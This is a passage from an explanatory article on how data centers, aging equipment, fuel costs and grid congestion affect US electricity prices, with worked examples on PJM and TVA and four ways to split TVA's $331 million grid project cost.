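Energy prices also include some of the cost of a crowded grid. When a line reaches its limit and no power plant can relieve it, PJM includes a penalty, normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour, in its calculation of local prices. Monitoring Analytics found that these penalties caused 45 percent of the increase in real-time energy prices in the first half of 2026. On May 26, lines in Virginia's "Data Center Alley" exceeded their limits for several hours.

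But most of the problems on PJM's 500-kilovolt lines came during Winter Storm Fern in January. PJM also triggered many of the penalties by lowering a line's limit in its own software, a practice the monitor considers wrong about 94 percent of the time. Data centers, a storm and an operating rule can therefore all contribute to the same price increase.

### Old equipment, storms and fuel

Replacing old equipment raises bills even when demand does not grow. Suppose a utility built a line in 1975 for $5 million and paid off the loan long ago. Replacing it today would cost $35 million. On the loan terms described earlier, customers would pay about $2.2 million a year for a line that carries no more power than the old one.

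The senators' own figures show that a third of transmission equipment and half of distribution equipment is aging. This weakens their case against data centers, because utilities would have to do much of the coming construction anyway. Data centers can still add to the cost if they force utilities to replace equipment sooner or with something larger.

Beer and colleagues list other reasons for higher rates, including inflation, natural gas prices, wildfire prevention and protection against extreme weather. In PJM, fuel and related costs caused about 35 percent of the increase in real-time energy prices in the first half of 2026. Lucy Qiu, a public policy professor at the University of Maryland, told NPR that fuel costs were very important and that utilities would have had to replace some substations and lines anyway.

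The most detailed national work comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, and the consulting firm Brattle. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) compares states to see how prices varied with demand, solar and wind power, gas prices, storms and wildfires. Brattle's slides, *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends*, show that retail prices have kept pace with inflation on average, with large differences between states. Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) reports that the 2026 update reached largely the same conclusions.

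Average rates nationwide can keep pace with inflation even when rates in one region rise sharply. Beer and colleagues cite a study by another consulting firm, Bates White, that found the largest growth in demand and the smallest rate increases in Texas and Virginia. It found the largest rate increases in California and New York, where demand fell. Beer and colleagues write that the Berkeley study found a similar pattern except in PJM.

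These comparisons do not prove that growth lowers prices. Data center developers look for cheap power, so low prices may attract growth instead of resulting from it. High prices can also reduce demand, as when households install solar panels. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies show only correlation and that most are retrospective.

### When growth lowers rates

Much of what a utility spends on plants and lines stays the same however much electricity it sells. If a new customer uses spare capacity, the utility can divide those fixed costs over more sales. Rates fall if the new customer adds less fixed cost per megawatt-hour than the existing average:

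added fixed cost ÷ added sales < existing fixed cost ÷ existing sales

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh), so it needs to collect $50 per MWh to cover them. A data center then buys another 1 million MWh a year.

| Added fixed cost per year | New total | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (spare capacity) | $510 million | $46 |
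| $50 million | $550 million | $50 |
| $100 million (new plants and lines) | $600 million | $55 |

These are averages for all customers. If the data center negotiates a discount, the others may pay more even when the average falls.

Growth is therefore most likely to lower rates where a utility has spare capacity, or where a data center can cut its use during the few hours when the grid is full. It is most likely to raise rates where demand grows faster than utilities and developers can build. Bowring said at a public event that PJM had "no spare capacity", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Centers Are Increasing Consumer Energy Costs In Mid-Atlantic, Say Panelists* (2026). PJM expects its summer peak to rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, found that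 obstacles outside the market were keeping new supply from growing fast enough.

TVA's financial position is harder to judge. The earlier estimate for its new plants was $2.4 million per megawatt. With 20 percent extra capacity to cover breakdowns, financing them would cost about $25 per megawatt-hour for a data center that uses power at a constant rate. Fuel and purchased power cost TVA another $28 per megawatt-hour on average. If the data center pays 6.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the assumed price after TVA's 10 percent increase, TVA collects $66 per megawatt-hour and has about $13 left after these costs.

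For a 100 MW data center, that comes to about $10 million a year for staff, maintenance and the grid, in addition to TVA's new capacity charge. A data center that stays for decades and needs few new lines could lower other customers' bills. But if it needs $200 million of new lines, the loan payments alone would exceed that $10 million a year. TVA would also have less left over if it had to burn more expensive fuel to serve the data center.

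### Why there is no single national number

Peskoe, the Harvard expert, told NPR that "a single, clean number" for the whole country is impossible because nondisclosure agreements hide much of what data centers pay. Without knowing those payments, researchers can estimate how much a data center adds to a utility's costs but not how much of that amount the data center has already paid. NPR cited a University of Mary Washington study that found such agreements in 80 percent of the Virginia localities with existing, approved or proposed data centers.

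The Senate investigators reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had regularly sought nondisclosure agreements. Microsoft said it would stop requiring them from local authorities and Amazon announced a similar policy, according to UA.News. Google and Meta did not agree to stop. Power rates could stay secret even without agreements with towns, because companies' confidential contracts with utilities are separate.

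Even full disclosure would not produce a single national price, because the same data center would affect costs differently in different places. In PJM, it can raise the auction price for everyone, while in TVA's territory the board averages most costs. State regulators also divide costs differently. Beer and colleagues cite an earlier E3 study of Amazon data centers in four utilities' territories, which found that the sites paid an average of $3.4 million more each than they cost to serve. That average does not show what happened at any one utility or on any one power line.

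All these estimates are for data centers, not AI specifically. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) explains that Lawrence Berkeley's estimate of national data center demand counts everything from telephone equipment and small-business server rooms to the largest AI campuses. Google's *Letter to Senators Warren, Van Hollen, and Blumenthal* points out that a data center's uses, including whether it does AI work, change over time. AI probably accounts for much of the recent growth, but attributing the full $29.4 billion to it would overstate its share.

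The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) could fill some of these gaps. Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told senators in April 2026 that the EIA planned a mandatory survey of data centers, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The survey would follow voluntary trials in Texas, Washington and the area around Northern Virginia, which the EIA expected to finish by September 30. Each company in the trials has to report on only one of its data centers.

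Warren and Senator Josh Hawley want the survey to cover the rates data centers pay, their deposits, their hourly and peak demand, and how much electricity their AI servers use compared with their ordinary cloud computing. They also asked for the cost of any grid upgrades data centers require and how utilities divide that cost among customers, according to *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (2026).

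The question about upgrades would be most useful for the dispute over shared lines. Abbey promised a survey, but not one that would include everything on the senators' list, and the agency must first publish its plans and take public comments. A survey also cannot directly measure what a utility would have built without a data center.

### Four ways to divide the $331 million

The amounts below illustrate how much the choice of rule would change data centers' share of the $331 million that TVA and its partners would pay. Neither TVA nor DOE has proposed charging data centers for these projects in any of these ways.

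| Rule | Data centers' part of the $331 million |
|---|---|
| Direct assignment | Nothing, except for lines that serve only a data center |
| Share of load | 10 percent, or about $33 million |
| Share of recent sales growth | Most of it, or more than $166 million |
| But-for test | Nothing, or the full cost of any project TVA would not have built without data centers |

**Direct assignment** charges a customer only for equipment that no one else uses. The projects TVA and DOE have described are mostly for towns and the wider network, so data centers would probably owe little or nothing beyond their ordinary rates. Even a data center that used 90 percent of a shared line would owe nothing extra for it.

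The **share of load** estimate uses data centers' 10 percent share of TVA's total load in 2025. But utilities build lines for peak demand, and data centers make up a smaller share of the peak because they use power steadily. Their average demand of about 1,960 MW would have been 6 percent of TVA's record September peak, which would reduce their share of the cost to about $20 million. Both calculations treat all 84 projects as if every TVA customer used them equally, although a second line to a small town in Mississippi, for example, doesn't help a data center in Memphis.

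**Share of recent sales growth** gives a much larger amount because TVA attributed most of its recent increase in sales to data centers. The rule makes sense for a line TVA builds to meet growth, but not for one that replaces a worn-out line or shortens outages. It can also assign data centers more than the whole cost. If data centers used 300 MW more and factories used 110 MW less, total demand would rise by 190 MW, and data centers would account for 158 percent of the growth.

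**The but-for test** depends on whether TVA would have built the projects without data centers. TVA's coalition had designed them by April 2024, when data centers were a smaller part of TVA's load. To qualify for the grant, TVA also had to argue that the projects lacked money. Both facts suggest that data centers caused few of the projects, if any.

The amount might not be zero, though, because TVA's planners may already have expected data centers in some places. One of the lines planned in Aberdeen, Mississippi, would serve an industrial park. If data centers were the reason for five projects of average cost, their share of the $331 million would be about $20 million. TVA could also enlarge a project before signing the final agreement with DOE, and if it did so for a data center, the data center would owe the extra cost.

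The choice between these rules matters very little to a typical household here. The $331 million would cost it 12 cents a month, and charging data centers 10 percent of the total would lower that by about one cent. The choice matters far more for the $13 billion TVA plans to invest by 2029, or for a small utility that has to pay for its own substation.

Several facts would show which rule fits which project:

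- **The location of each project and the customers it serves.** A line that serves only a data center is a clear case for direct assignment. A line that no data center uses should not be in the calculation at all.
- **TVA's plans from before April 2024.** These would show whether it had already scheduled the work and how much new demand it expected at each substation.
- **The age and condition of the old equipment.** This would show which lines were due for replacement anyway.
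- **Hourly demand on each line.** If a data center draws most of the power when a shared line is busiest, its share of that line's peak is a better guide than its share of TVA's total sales.
- **What data centers already pay toward the grid.** TVA could otherwise charge them twice for the same work, through their ordinary rates and again through a separate charge.

TVA should have most of this information, and some of it is probably in its grant application. DOE could publish the application with the list of projects, leaving out details that would make the grid easier to attack.
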